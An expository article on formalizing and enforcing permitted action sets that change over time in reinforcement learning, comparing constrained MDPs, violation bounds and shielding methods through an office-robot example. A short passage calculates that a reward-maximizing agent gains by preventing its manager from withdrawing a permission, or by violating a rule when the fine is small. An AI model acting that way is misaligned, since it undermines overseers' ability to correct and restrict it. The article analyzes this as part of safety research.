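# Permitted action sets that change over time: how to define and enforce them in sequential decision-making

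## What does it mean for the set of permitted actions to change?

In sequential decision-making, an agent acts step by step, and each action affects both the immediate result and later situations. In many applications, the agent is allowed to take only some of the actions it is capable of. These form its permitted action set, which often changes while the agent is working. For example, a person may answer a question or withdraw a permission, or a new observation may show that a route is less safe than the agent's designers assumed.

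Several research fields study parts of this problem: safe reinforcement learning, control theory, planning in which the agent asks a human user questions, corrigibility theory (the study of when an agent accepts correction), and the authorization of software agents. No single standard formalism covers all of it. The definition below therefore combines elements from these fields and does not appear in exactly this form in any of them.

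### The underlying model

The usual model of sequential decision-making is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which has states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. At each time step t, the agent observes the current state s_t and takes an action a_t. It then receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and action, which is the *Markov property*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each state. The agent seeks a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually makes later rewards count for less, so a reward of 10 that arrives one step later is worth 10γ. When the transition probabilities are unknown in advance, the agent has to find a good policy from experience, which is the task of *reinforcement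 learning*.

A textbook MDP can permit different actions in different states. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, a robot collects empty soda cans in an office. With a low battery it can search, wait or recharge. With a high battery it can only search or wait, because the model leaves out recharging as pointless. These rules don't change over time, so a high battery always allows the same two actions. Modellers also commonly let the set depend on time, as Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues (2018) note in *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets*.

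A changing permission is different from both. The robot can be in the same place with the same battery charge as yesterday but be permitted fewer actions, because somebody has since sent a message restricting it.

### The set, the input and the update rule

Let A(s) be the set of all actions in state s, and let A_k(s) be the subset that the agent may take after k updates. A_0(s) is the set at the start. An *update event* is a discrete moment at which the permitted set may change. The input h_k is whatever arrives while A_k is in force and prompts the next change, such as an answer, a correction, a sensor reading or a notice of withdrawal. The *update rule* U turns the old set and the new input into the next set:

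A_(k+1) = U(A_k, h_k)

When written without a state, A_k is the collection of permitted action sets for all states, because a single input can change the options in many states at once. The collection does not change between events. The recursion has the same form as the state-update function that *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) uses to describe agents in general. That function computes the new internal state from the old internal state, the last action and the new observation.

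Time steps and updates run on separate counters. A hundred steps may pass without an update, and two updates may fall between one step and the next. Let k(t) be the number of updates in force when the agent acts at time t. The agent complies if

a_t ∈ A_(k(t))(s_t) for every t.

The agent must comply at every step, so a low average rate of violations is not enough, and neither is a total within a fixed budget. The relevant set is the one in force at step t, which may differ from the one in force when the agent made its plan. A policy that chooses at random complies only if it gives probability zero to every action outside the set. If it picks a forbidden action with probability 1/1000 at each step, it does not comply, even if it gets through a long run without a violation. A_k(s) must contain at least one action in every state the agent can reach, since otherwise the agent could not comply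 there.

For example, an office robot in the mail room has a parcel to deliver. It can deliver the parcel through a laboratory (reward 10), deliver it by the hallway (reward 6) or wait (reward 0). At first it is permitted only to use the hallway or wait. The first update permits the laboratory route, and a later one withdraws that permission.

| k | Input that led to this set | A_k(mail room) | Best permitted reward |
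|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | hallway, wait | 6 |
| 1 | the laboratory manager permits the route | laboratory, hallway, wait | 10 |
| 2 | the manager withdraws the permission | hallway, wait | 6 |

The rewards are the same in all three rows. The laboratory route is worth 10 throughout, including while the robot may not take it.

The manager in this example permits or forbids an action by name. Often people forbid a state instead, as in "the robot must never be inside the laboratory", and the permitted actions must be worked out from that. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a directly stated set *specified* and one that follows from state constraints *derived*. In *SafeAdapt* (2026), an action belongs to the safe set if it guarantees that the next state is safe. Looking one step ahead may not be enough. If a narrow corridor leads only to the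 laboratory and the robot cannot turn round in it, entering the corridor must be forbidden too. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) therefore accept an action only if every state it can lead to is safe and has at least one acceptable action. With derived sets, a short input about one room can thus change A_k(s) in states some distance away.

### Four choices that fix the update rule

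So far U could be any function. To specify U, a definition has to state who or what triggers an update; whether updates can add actions, remove them, or both; whether the agent sees the new set before it acts; and which actions are permitted when nobody has said anything.

A person often triggers a change to the permitted set. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), the agent asks its user a question, and the answer triggers the change. In *Where to Add Actions in Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2017), a human decides when to add an action, the agent picks the state that needs one, and the change takes effect between runs of the task. The agent's own data can also trigger a change. Some of the methods that Krasowski and colleagues survey start from a cautious set of safe states and extend it as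 the agent gains experience. Because no person reviews the individual updates, someone has to decide beforehand how much experience is enough.

Research on norms in multi-agent systems has terms for the direction of a change. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) compares two sets of norms by the courses of events that violate them. A revision is a *relaxation* if strictly fewer courses of events count as violations afterwards, a *strengthening* if strictly more do, and an *alteration* in all other cases. In one of the paper's examples, a 10 km road has a speed limit of 15 km/h, and the system's designer wants no car on the road for longer than 35 minutes. A car that obeys the limit takes 40 minutes and so misses the target. Raising the limit to 20 km/h is a relaxation and cuts the trip to 30 minutes. Swapping which of two cars must give way on a narrow stretch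 is an alteration, because it permits behavior that was forbidden and forbids behavior that was permitted.

A change to the permitted action sets is a relaxation if A_k(s) ⊆ A_(k+1)(s) in every state s and at least one set grows. Every policy that complied before still complies, so the best achievable reward cannot fall. When actions are removed, the best achievable reward can fall, and a plan that complied when the agent made it can violate the new rules partway through.

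Whether a change adds or removes permissions also determines how much it matters that the agent learns of it in time. If the office robot learns of the first update late, it takes the hallway and forgoes 4 units of reward, but if it learns of the withdrawal late, it drives into a laboratory where it is no longer permitted. Many models assume that the agent learns of changes in time. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), which deals with changes in the agent's task and surroundings, assumes that the agent knows when each change occurs. Another option is to rely less on what the agent observes. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) defines an admissible action set for each time step, and the system replaces any proposed action outside that set before execution. The agent's behaviour can then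 comply even when its policy is out of date. In the compliance condition above, a_t is therefore the action that the agent executes, which may differ from the one its policy proposed.

The last choice is whether actions are allowed or forbidden by default. Under *default-deny*, any action that nobody has explicitly allowed is forbidden. Zhang and colleagues sort the features of the environment into those the agent may change, those it must leave alone and those it has no information about. Their agent treats the unknown features as locked until the user says it may change them. The verification function of Krasowski and colleagues similarly treats any action it cannot verify as unsafe, so it may reject harmless actions but never passes a harmful one, provided its underlying model is correct. A list of prohibitions instead allows any action it leaves out.

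The two conventions differ only on actions the rules don't mention, but these include every action nobody thought of. Default-deny has a drawback too. Zhang and colleagues point out that a policy that leaves every unapproved feature unchanged may perform worse than necessary, and may not exist at all. The office robot works under default-deny, so it may not enter the laboratory before the first update, because no rule yet mentions the laboratory.

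### Unavailable actions and forbidden actions

Related research studies action sets that change for reasons other than permission. *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) defines a *lifelong MDP*, which begins with no actions. Before each episode (one run of the task from start to finish), a random draw determines whether new actions arrive, and if they do, a second draw determines which ones. The new batch, h_k, joins the existing set, A_k, so the update rule in the notation used here is U(A_k, h_k) = A_k ∪ h_k. States, rewards and the effects of the older actions stay the same. The agent observes the new actions but does not know the process that produces them. Typical cases are a robot that receives extra control components and a prescription system that must account for new drugs.

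Chandak and colleagues also bound how much an agent loses by having only the actions that have arrived so far. They assume that all possible actions, present and future, lie in a space in which nearby actions have similar effects. Let ρ measure how quickly effects change across that space, ε_k how widely spaced the available actions are, and R_max the largest possible reward. The best policy after k changes then falls short of a policy with access to every possible action by at most

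γρε_k R_max / (1 − γ)².

For γ = 0.9, the bound equals 90ρε_k R_max. Two policies can differ in value by at most 20R_max at that discount factor, so the bound is informative only when ρε_k is below about 0.22. The shortfall tends to zero as k grows, provided that new actions can come from every part of the space.

That result depends on the set only growing. If actions can also be removed, a gap that earlier additions closed can reopen. This happens to the office robot when the manager withdraws permission for the laboratory, and the best permitted reward falls from 10 back to 6.

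A more basic difference is that the lifelong MDP describes which actions an agent is able to take, while a permission describes which actions it is allowed to take. *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available* (2019) lists failed actuators and out-of-stock products as reasons an action may be unavailable. No policy can move a broken arm or sell an item that is not there, so nobody has to enforce an availability constraint. The office robot's motors still work after the withdrawal, so it can still take the forbidden action, and somebody has to ensure that it doesn't.

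One way to secure compliance is to make the forbidden action unavailable, for example by locking the laboratory door. Norm researchers call this *regimentation*. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) observes that regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible. The alternative, as Dell'Anna and colleagues describe it, is to leave the violation possible and attach a sanction. A sanction does not guarantee compliance, however, because the agent can still choose the violation. Suppose the robot pays a fine f each time it enters the laboratory without permission. A reward-maximizing robot compares 10 − f with 6 and enters whenever f is below 4. Changing the fine can therefore change the robot's behaviour without changing A_k.

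### Folding the permitted set into the state

When the permitted set changes, the robot's location alone no longer satisfies the Markov property, because two visits to the mail room can offer different actions and lead to different futures. According to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, this is a shortcoming of the chosen state, which must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Murphy says more generally that the Markov assumption is not restrictive, because one can always enlarge the state until it holds. The remedy here is to plan over pairs (s, A_k) instead of s alone. The robot then has two actions in (mail room, {hallway, wait}) and three in (mail room, {laboratory, hallway, wait}). The result is an ordinary MDP, to which standard solution methods apply.

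Boutilier and colleagues carry out this construction for sets that vary at random, such as the advertisements with budget left at a given moment. In their model, chance draws a fresh set at every visit to a state, independently of earlier draws. Permissions persist, so the probability of the next set has to depend on the current one. If at most one update occurs per step, the transition probabilities of the enlarged MDP are

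P((s′, A′) | (s, A), a) = P(s′ | s, a) · P(A′ | A, s, a, s′).

The first factor comes from the original MDP. The second is the total probability of all inputs h for which U(A, h) = A′, and it models how updates arrive. Sometimes the pair needs a further entry, such as a delivery counter when a permission lapses after three deliveries. Without the counter, the state omits information that affects the future.

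The enlarged state space can be very big, because m actions allow up to 2^m possible sets in a single state, which is over a billion for m = 30. Persistence makes it bigger still, because the current permissions in distant rooms affect the value of going there, so the enlarged state must record them too. Boutilier and colleagues avoid this growth in their model by showing that the value of an available action does not depend on which other actions are available. The agent then needs only one fixed ranking of the actions per state, and it takes the highest-ranked action available.

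That independence fails for permissions that last. With a single parcel, γ = 0.9, and a probability of 1/6 per step that the manager grants a missing permission, waiting one step is worth 9 if the laboratory is already open and stays open, but only 6 if it is still closed. The problem usually stays manageable because real permissions have structure. For the office robot, one bit recording whether the laboratory is open replaces the entire collection of sets.

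Folding also requires a fixed list of actions to draw the permitted ones from. Chandak and colleagues note that folding does not work for the lifelong MDP, where there is no such list and the state space would have to change between episodes. Permissions over known actions avoid this problem, since the laboratory route is in A(s) from the beginning.

The update model is the hardest part to supply, and planning without it can lead to poor decisions. Boutilier and colleagues give an example with two states. In the first, the agent earns 1/2 whether it stays or moves to the second. It can return from the second by an action that earns 1 but is available only with probability p, or by one that earns 0 and is always available. An agent that plans as though every action were always available keeps moving between the states, alternately earning 1/2 and an average of p. If p is below 1/2, it would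 earn more by staying in the first state.

The office robot faces a similar choice before the first update. It can deliver its parcel by the hallway now for 6, or wait for permission to use the laboratory. If permission arrives with probability q at each step, the value W of waiting until it comes satisfies

W = γ(10q + (1 − q)W).

At γ = 0.9, this exceeds 6 exactly when q is greater than 1/6. Both courses comply at every step, so choosing the better one requires an estimate of how the manager behaves as well as the permitted set.

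The second factor in the transition formula contains the agent's own action a, so the agent may be able to influence its permissions. Suppose that asking the manager for permission takes one step and the manager agrees half the time. Asking is then worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6) = 7.2, more than the 6 from an immediate hallway delivery. The agent may also gain by preventing a withdrawal of permission. If the laboratory is open and another parcel is due at the next step, an action that prevented an otherwise certain withdrawal would be worth up to 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 to a robot that maximizes reward in the enlarged MDP.

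## How does this differ from a constrained Markov decision process?

The usual way to add a safety requirement to an MDP is to attach a cost to actions and limit the total. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) has the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards of an ordinary MDP, plus a cost function c(s, a) and a budget d. The agent looks for a policy that solves

maximise E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)] subject to E[Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d.

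Both expectations average over randomness in the environment and the policy. Many papers use fixed-length episodes and drop the discount factor. A problem with several kinds of cost has a budget for each.

Designers can use either a CMDP or a permitted action set to keep a robot out of a laboratory. The CMDP's budget limits an average over all possible runs, while the permitted set limits every action in every run.

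### The office robot with a budget

Suppose the office robot makes a single delivery. As before, the laboratory route earns 10, the hallway 6 and waiting 0. Taking the laboratory route now costs 1, the other two actions cost nothing, and d = 0.2. Waiting is never worthwhile, so the policy only has to choose the probability p of going through the laboratory. The expected reward is 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p, and the expected cost is p. The best policy sets p = 0.2, the largest value that d allows, and has an expected reward of 6.8.

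Under the permitted set {hallway, wait}, the robot earns a reward of 6 and never enters the laboratory. The CMDP policy earns 0.8 more by taking the forbidden route on one delivery in five.

Each delivery costs either 0 or 1, so one through the laboratory costs five times the budget of 0.2. The policy still satisfies the constraint because the expected cost averages over laboratory and hallway deliveries. The best policy also has to be random, since always using the laboratory exceeds the budget and always using the hallway leaves it unspent. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, make the same observation about constrained bandits, which are decision problems with a single state.

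Many solution methods replace the budget with a penalty on cost. The *Lagrangian* is the expected reward minus λ(expected cost − d), where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the penalty per unit of cost. For a fixed λ, the agent solves an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc. The method then raises λ if the resulting policy exceeds the budget and lowers it if the policy stays under. For the robot, the Lagrangian equals 6 + 0.2λ + (4 − λ)p. The robot always takes the laboratory when λ is below 4 and never does when λ is above 4. At λ = 4, every p gives the optimal value of 6.8, so the method must still find the mixture that meets the budget. This is also the fine at which the robot of the previous section stopped gaining from a violation. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) proves that the search for λ need not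 go above H/ρ when each of the H steps in an episode earns a reward of at most 1. Here ρ is the largest margin by which any policy can stay under every budget, and the requirement that ρ be positive is called *Slater's condition*.

### When the two coincide

A CMDP can express a permitted action set exactly. Let the cost c_k(s, a) be 1 if a is outside A_k(s) and 0 otherwise, and let the cost limit d be 0. Because no cost is negative, the expected total cost can be zero only if the policy takes a forbidden action with probability zero at every step. Each update to the permitted set replaces c_k with c_(k+1).

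The budget has to be exactly zero. With a small budget d, the robot earns 6 + 4d and enters the laboratory with probability d. Cutting the budget from 0.2 to 0.001 removes nearly all the extra reward, but the robot still enters the laboratory once per thousand deliveries on average. The costs must also be non-negative. If some actions cost −1, an agent can use them to offset the cost of a forbidden action.

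A constraint that binds at every step gives the same result without a budget. Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, require each action to satisfy c(s, a) ≤ τ for a known threshold τ. They note that this is equivalent to an MDP without constraints but with smaller action sets,

A_safe(s) = {a : c(s, a) ≤ τ}.

The equation for the best achievable value in a state keeps its usual form, except that the maximum runs over the permitted actions, A_safe(s), instead of all actions. Standard methods therefore apply, and at least one optimal policy is deterministic. *Constrained Goal-directed Planar Graph Generation with Grammar-based Reinforcement Learning* (Hochuli, Miele and colleagues, 2026) uses this result in a system that draws networks one piece at a time. An action is permitted only if the resulting drawing has no crossing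 edges and meets limits on lengths, angles and connections.

Amani and colleagues assume that every state has a known safe action. In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) assume only that a safe policy exists from the initial state, so an action whose cost is at most τ could lead to a state where every action's cost exceeds τ. They build the sets of safe actions backwards from the end of the episode. At the last step, an action is safe if its cost is at most τ. At each earlier step, it must also lead only to states that have a safe action at the next step. In the earlier example of the one-way corridor, this recursion first removes the move into the laboratory, then the move into the corridor.

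The zero-budget case also violates Slater's condition. If costs cannot be negative and the budget is zero, no policy can have a cost below the budget, so ρ = 0 and the bound H/ρ on the Lagrange multiplier becomes infinite. An algorithm whose guarantee requires a positive ρ therefore has no guarantee when the budget is zero, which is the only budget that reproduces a permitted set.

### Between a budget and a permitted set

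Several forms of constraint are stricter than a limit on an expected total but leave the agent more freedom than a list of permitted actions. They differ in what must stay within the limit.

*Step-wise* constraints, like those of Amani and colleagues, limit the cost of each action. In many of these models the cost is random and the limit applies to its mean. With a limit of τ = 0.2, the agent may repeatedly take an action that causes damage worth 1 with probability 0.1, because the mean cost is only 0.1. A weaker version limits the expected cost at each time step. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) mentions this version as a separate line of work. Its expectation also averages over the policy's random choice of actions, so the robot that enters the laboratory one time in five satisfies the constraint.

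*Anytime* constraints limit the accumulated cost at every moment of a run. McMahan and Zhu introduced them in 2024. Gan and Mandal report that a policy based only on the current state is generally not good enough, and that the agent must also track extra information such as its accumulated cost. Suppose the robot makes ten deliveries with an anytime budget of 1. It can use the laboratory once and must then use the hallway, for a total of 10 + 9 × 6 = 64. This constraint can be written as a changing permitted set. The laboratory is in A_0(mail room) but not in A_1(mail room), and the input h_0 that triggers the update is the cost the robot has just incurred.

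Gan and Mandal's *subprocess* constraints require that, after every history the policy can reach, the expected discounted cost from that point on is at most θ(s), a threshold that depends on the current state. Suppose the robot has to walk to the laboratory door before entering and can still turn back there, the threshold is 0.2 in every state, and there is no discounting. A CMDP policy may walk to the door one time in five and then always enter. A subprocess constraint forbids this because the expected remaining cost at the door would be 1. Once at the door, the robot must still turn back at least four times in five.

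For the single delivery from the mail room with a limit of 0.2, the four forms give these results:

| Constraint | What must stay within 0.2 | Best policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMDP | expected total cost from the start | laboratory with probability 0.2 | 6.8 |
| Step-wise | cost of each action taken | hallway | 6 |
| Anytime | cost accumulated in the run so far | hallway | 6 |
| Subprocess | expected remaining cost after every reachable history | laboratory with probability 0.2 | 6.8 |

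Subprocess constraints can make the best action depend on how the agent reached the current state. In Gan and Mandal's example, the process starts in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability and then moves to s₃. One action in s₃ has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the other has zero reward and zero cost. The cost threshold is 0 in s₁ and 1 elsewhere. A policy that depends only on the current state must always take the zero-cost action, because otherwise a run from s₁ would exceed its threshold, so it earns nothing. A policy that also uses the starting state can take the costly action after s₂ and earns γ/2 on average. Finding even an approximately optimal policy that depends only on the current state is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known or expected. Gan and Mandal give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a policy with memory whose reward is within ε of the optimum and whose cost exceeds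 each threshold by at most δ. The only memory this policy needs is a target for the remaining reward and cost, which it updates after each step.

### Constraints that change between episodes

So far the costs and budgets have been fixed, but in a large literature on online learning they can change from one episode to the next. In each of N episodes, the learner chooses a policy π_i, the environment sets the rewards and costs, and the learner then observes some or all of them. V_i(π) is the expected reward of policy π in episode i, and G_i(π) is its expected cost minus the budget, so a positive G_i(π) is a violation.

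*Regret* compares the learner with the best fixed policy π* that it could have chosen in hindsight:

R_N = Σ_i [V_i(π*) − V_i(π_i)].

*Cumulative violation* is Σ_i G_i(π_i). *Positive violation* is Σ_i max(G_i(π_i), 0), so a cautious episode cannot offset a bad one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2023) gives the example of a cost that alternates between −1 and +1 over 100 episodes, for which the cumulative violation is 0 and the positive violation is 50. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) argues for positive violation with the example of a self-driving car, which cannot undo a crash by avoiding a later collision.

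Researchers usually aim for *sublinear* regret and violation, meaning that both grow more slowly than N, so their averages per episode tend to zero. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, proved that no algorithm can guarantee both when the constraints may change arbitrarily and π* only has to satisfy them on average. Their counterexample is a repeated game in which the player has two actions and the opponent has two moves, here called fast and slow for the player and lenient and strict for the opponent. The player's average cost must not exceed 0.

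| | Lenient round | Strict round |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | reward 1, cost −1 | reward 1, cost +1 |
| Slow | reward 0, cost −1 | reward −1, cost −1 |

The opponent plays strict rounds until fast makes up at most three quarters of the player's choices so far, then plays an equal number of lenient rounds and repeats the cycle. If the share of fast choices never falls to three quarters, the strict rounds go on forever and the average cost settles at 1/2 or more, which breaks the constraint. Otherwise, exactly half of all rounds have been strict by the end of each cycle, so always playing fast would have given an average cost of 0 and an average reward of 1. The player has chosen slow in at least an eighth of the rounds and has earned at most 7/8 on average. The regret at the end of each cycle is therefore at least N/8, which is linear in N.

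The player gave up reward to satisfy a constraint that later turned out to be loose enough to meet without the sacrifice. Mannor and colleagues also work out what a player can guarantee. In this game, when half the rounds are strict, that is an average reward of 1/2 instead of 1.

The benchmark in this proof does not comply with a permitted set, because it plays fast in every strict round and makes up for it in the lenient ones. If permission to use the laboratory comes and goes, the corresponding benchmark enters on closed days and offsets this with the open days. An agent that obeys a permitted set will fall short of this benchmark simply because it obeys.

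### What later algorithms achieve

Later work avoids the impossibility result either by limiting how much the constraints change or by comparing the learner with a weaker benchmark. The rates below leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

In their 2024 paper, Stradi and colleagues measure change by a *corruption* C. This is the total distance, over all episodes, between the actual cost functions and the single fixed cost function closest to them, or the same total for rewards if that is larger. Their algorithm has regret and positive violation of order √N + C, although the learner observes only the rewards and costs of the actions it takes. When C is given, the algorithm doesn't need Slater's condition. When C is unknown, another version runs about log₂N copies of the algorithm with different guesses for C and learns which copy to follow. This version requires Slater's condition and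 a known lower bound on ρ.

This measure suits brief interruptions better than lasting changes of permission. If the laboratory is closed on 30 scattered days out of 10,000, C is 30 and √N is 100, so the guarantee is useful. If the laboratory closes permanently after day 5,000, the cost of entering is 0 for the first half of the days and 1 for the rest. Any fixed cost between 0 and 1 differs from these daily costs by a total of 5,000, so C = N/2. A single permanent withdrawal therefore makes the bound linear in N, which is too weak to be useful.

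Stradi and colleagues improved on this in 2026 for problems with a single state. Their C counts only changes in the constraints, so rewards may vary arbitrarily. If the learner sees the costs of all actions after each round, regret and positive violation are again of order √N + C. If it sees only the cost of the action it took, the violation bound stays the same but the regret bound grows to √N + C√N. In the example with 30 closed days, the regret bound rises from about 130 to 3,100. Stradi and colleagues assume that some strategy strictly satisfies the constraints in every round.

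A bound based on the number of changes gives a better result for lasting withdrawals. *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers constraints that stay constant except at S moments, as when maintenance reduces the capacity of a network. Total violation over N rounds is of order √(SN), so one permanent closure in 10,000 rounds gives about 100. The algorithm adjusts its penalty after detecting an abrupt change. It reduced violation by 53–69% on synthetic tests and by up to 53% on real data, compared with methods that do not use the pattern of change. However, the setting is simpler than a CMDP because decisions have no effect on later states and the whole constraint becomes known after each round. It also assumes that a single decision strictly satisfies all the constraints.

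The other approach changes the benchmark by requiring its policy to satisfy the constraint in every episode. With this benchmark, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints*, let the costs change arbitrarily and still achieve √N regret and √N positive violation, without Slater's condition. This doesn't contradict Mannor and colleagues, whose benchmark was less restricted. In the fast-and-slow game, a policy that meets the new requirement can play fast at most half the time, which earns 1/4 on average when half the rounds are strict, compared with 1 for the earlier benchmark. Zhu and colleagues also assume that rewards come from a fixed distribution and that the learner sees the full cost function after each episode. Of these results, theirs is the closest to a permitted action set, because the benchmark policy cannot offset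 a violation in one episode with slack in another.

*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) gives one algorithm for two cases. If the costs come from a fixed distribution, regret and positive violation are both of order √N, even if no policy satisfies the constraints by a margin. If the costs change arbitrarily, violation is still of order √N, but good episodes may now offset bad ones. Regret is then measured against only a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the reward that an unconstrained agent could earn, where ρ is the margin by which the safest policy satisfies the constraints at its worst step. For a margin of 0.25, that fraction is one fifth.

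That guarantee is hard to use for permissions. If permitted actions have a cost of 0 and forbidden ones a cost of 1, no policy has any margin, so ρ = 0 and the guaranteed fraction is zero. Giving permitted actions a cost of −1 would create a margin, but each permitted action would then help offset the cost of a forbidden one.

Other recent results concern changing rewards under stable constraints. *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) bounds regret and violation at order N^(3/4) in environments too large to list state by state. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) improves this to the optimal rate in N and remains computationally feasible for large state spaces. In both papers, the costs come from a fixed distribution, so the results apply to an agent whose task keeps changing while its permissions stay the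 same.

When permissions change over time, the most natural benchmark would also change, taking the best permitted action at each moment. *Bandits in Flux* (2026) uses a changing benchmark for bandits with adversarial constraints. Worst-case guarantees against such a benchmark are impossible without limits on how much the problem changes, so the paper assumes such limits.

### Why slowly growing violation is not compliance

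A violation bound of order √N allows about 100 units of violation in 10,000 episodes and about 1,000 in a million. The average per episode falls from 1/100 to 1/1,000, while the total grows tenfold. Compliance with a permitted action set requires the total to be zero. *Bandits in Flux* accurately describes sublinear violation as remaining feasible "on average over time".

A cumulative bound also does not limit when violations happen. They may all fall in the days after a permission is withdrawn, when the learner is still acting on old estimates. If the manager closed the laboratory because of a chemical spill, violations on those days matter most.

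Another problem is that many of these measures count the policy's expected cost rather than the cost of what the agent does. Under the budget of 0.2, the robot that enters the laboratory one time in five has zero positive violation in every episode. Stradi and colleagues (2026) explain that they measure the random strategy because even the optimal strategy would have linear violation if they counted the actions taken. Each time the robot enters, it exceeds the budget by 0.8, and it enters in a fifth of deliveries, so the total would be about 0.16N over N deliveries, or 160 over 1,000.

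The phrase "hard constraints" does not settle the matter either. Stradi and colleagues (2025) list three meanings: sublinear positive violation, positive violation that stays below a constant, and satisfaction of the constraints in every episode. Even the third applies to the expected cost of each episode's policy, so the one-in-five robot would satisfy it.

Part of the violation in these results occurs because the learner has to discover the constraints. Wei and colleagues prove that if a learner starts without knowing which actions are safe and has to find out by trying them, its positive violation must grow at least as fast as √(HN) in the worst case. Zuo and colleagues show that the growth can be much slower, polylogarithmic in N, if every unsafe action exceeds the threshold by a fixed margin, but the violation is still not zero. Amani and colleagues' algorithm avoids violations from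 the first step, with high probability. Before each episode, it computes a subset of actions that the data so far show to be safe, and the agent chooses only from that subset. The algorithm needs a known safe action in every state to start.

An agent with an explicit permitted set is usually better off. The office robot learns from the manager's notice that the laboratory is closed, so it doesn't need to enter to find out. If an agent receives A_k before it acts, it can comply from the first step after the update, however often the permission changes. It may still have to learn which permitted action yields the most reward, but it can do so without leaving the permitted set. The difficulty returns when nobody can list the forbidden actions in advance and the agent has to infer them, for example from human labels.

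### Where a budget fits better

Liu and colleagues note that requiring feasibility in every round can be too restrictive, and that occasionally no action may be feasible. Suppose the office robot bumps into somebody on one hallway trip in 10,000, however carefully it drives. A rule against any action that could cause a collision would rule out the hallway as well as the laboratory, and the robot could only wait. A budget of one expected collision per 5,000 deliveries would let it work while limiting the harm.

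The distinction is between what the agent does and what happens as a result. The robot fully controls whether it turns towards the laboratory, so a person can reasonably demand that it never do so. It only influences whether somebody steps out of a doorway, so the most anyone can require is a limit on the probability of that happening. Budgets also suit resources whose use adds up over time. Mannor and colleagues give the example of a wireless transmitter that must keep its average power below a threshold. Using more power now and less later does no harm, so one period can reasonably offset another.

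A designer can use both kinds of limit in the same problem:

maximise expected reward subject to π(a | s) = 0 for every a outside A_k(s), and expected collisions ≤ d.

The first condition keeps the robot out of the laboratory while it lacks permission. The second limits the risk of the routes that remain. If using even the safest permitted route for every delivery would exceed the risk budget, the robot can take that route only some of the time and must otherwise wait. Someone must then change the permissions or the budget for every parcel to be delivered.

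Using up a budget can also trigger an update to the permitted set. Gan and Mandal describe online services whose operators set an "error budget" for how often a service may fail to meet its targets. While some of the budget remains, engineers may release changes that carry some risk. Once failures have used it up, the operators may freeze new software releases, which removes that action from the engineers' permitted set.

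## How is the current set enforced on a policy?

When the manager withdraws permission for the laboratory, the office robot's policy gives the laboratory route the same probability as before. Most designs therefore place a component between the policy and the environment to let only permitted actions through. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) distinguishes three ways to do this: masking, replacement and projection.

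### Masking, replacement and projection

*Masking* removes the forbidden actions before the policy chooses. The mask sets their probabilities to zero and divides the others by their sum:

π_k(a | s) = π(a | s) / Σ_(b ∈ A_k(s)) π(b | s) for a in A_k(s), and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that in the mail room the robot's policy takes the laboratory route with probability 0.5, takes the hallway with probability 0.3 and waits with probability 0.2. Once the laboratory is forbidden, the remaining probabilities sum to 0.5, so the hallway gets 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and waiting gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The formula divides by zero if the policy gives every permitted action probability zero, as a policy that always takes the laboratory route does.

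*Replacement* lets the policy propose an action first. A permitted proposal goes through unchanged, and the component substitutes another action for a forbidden one. According to Jin and colleagues, the usual substitute is either the output of a fixed fallback controller or a safe action found by random sampling. Every version below complies with the permitted set {hallway, wait}, but the expected rewards for a single decision differ a good deal:

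| Method | Hallway | Wait | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Replace with waiting | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Replace with a random permitted action | 0.55 | 0.45 | 3.3 |
| Replace with the hallway | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.8 |

Designers often choose a fallback like waiting because it is easy to prove safe, but the agent then loses reward every time the safeguard overrides its action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) reduces this loss by letting the agent propose several actions in order of preference. Jin and colleagues instead simulate the next few steps with the safeguard active, update the agent's value estimates from the simulation, and use them to choose the next action. In their grid-world experiments, even a short simulation could be enough to find the best path.

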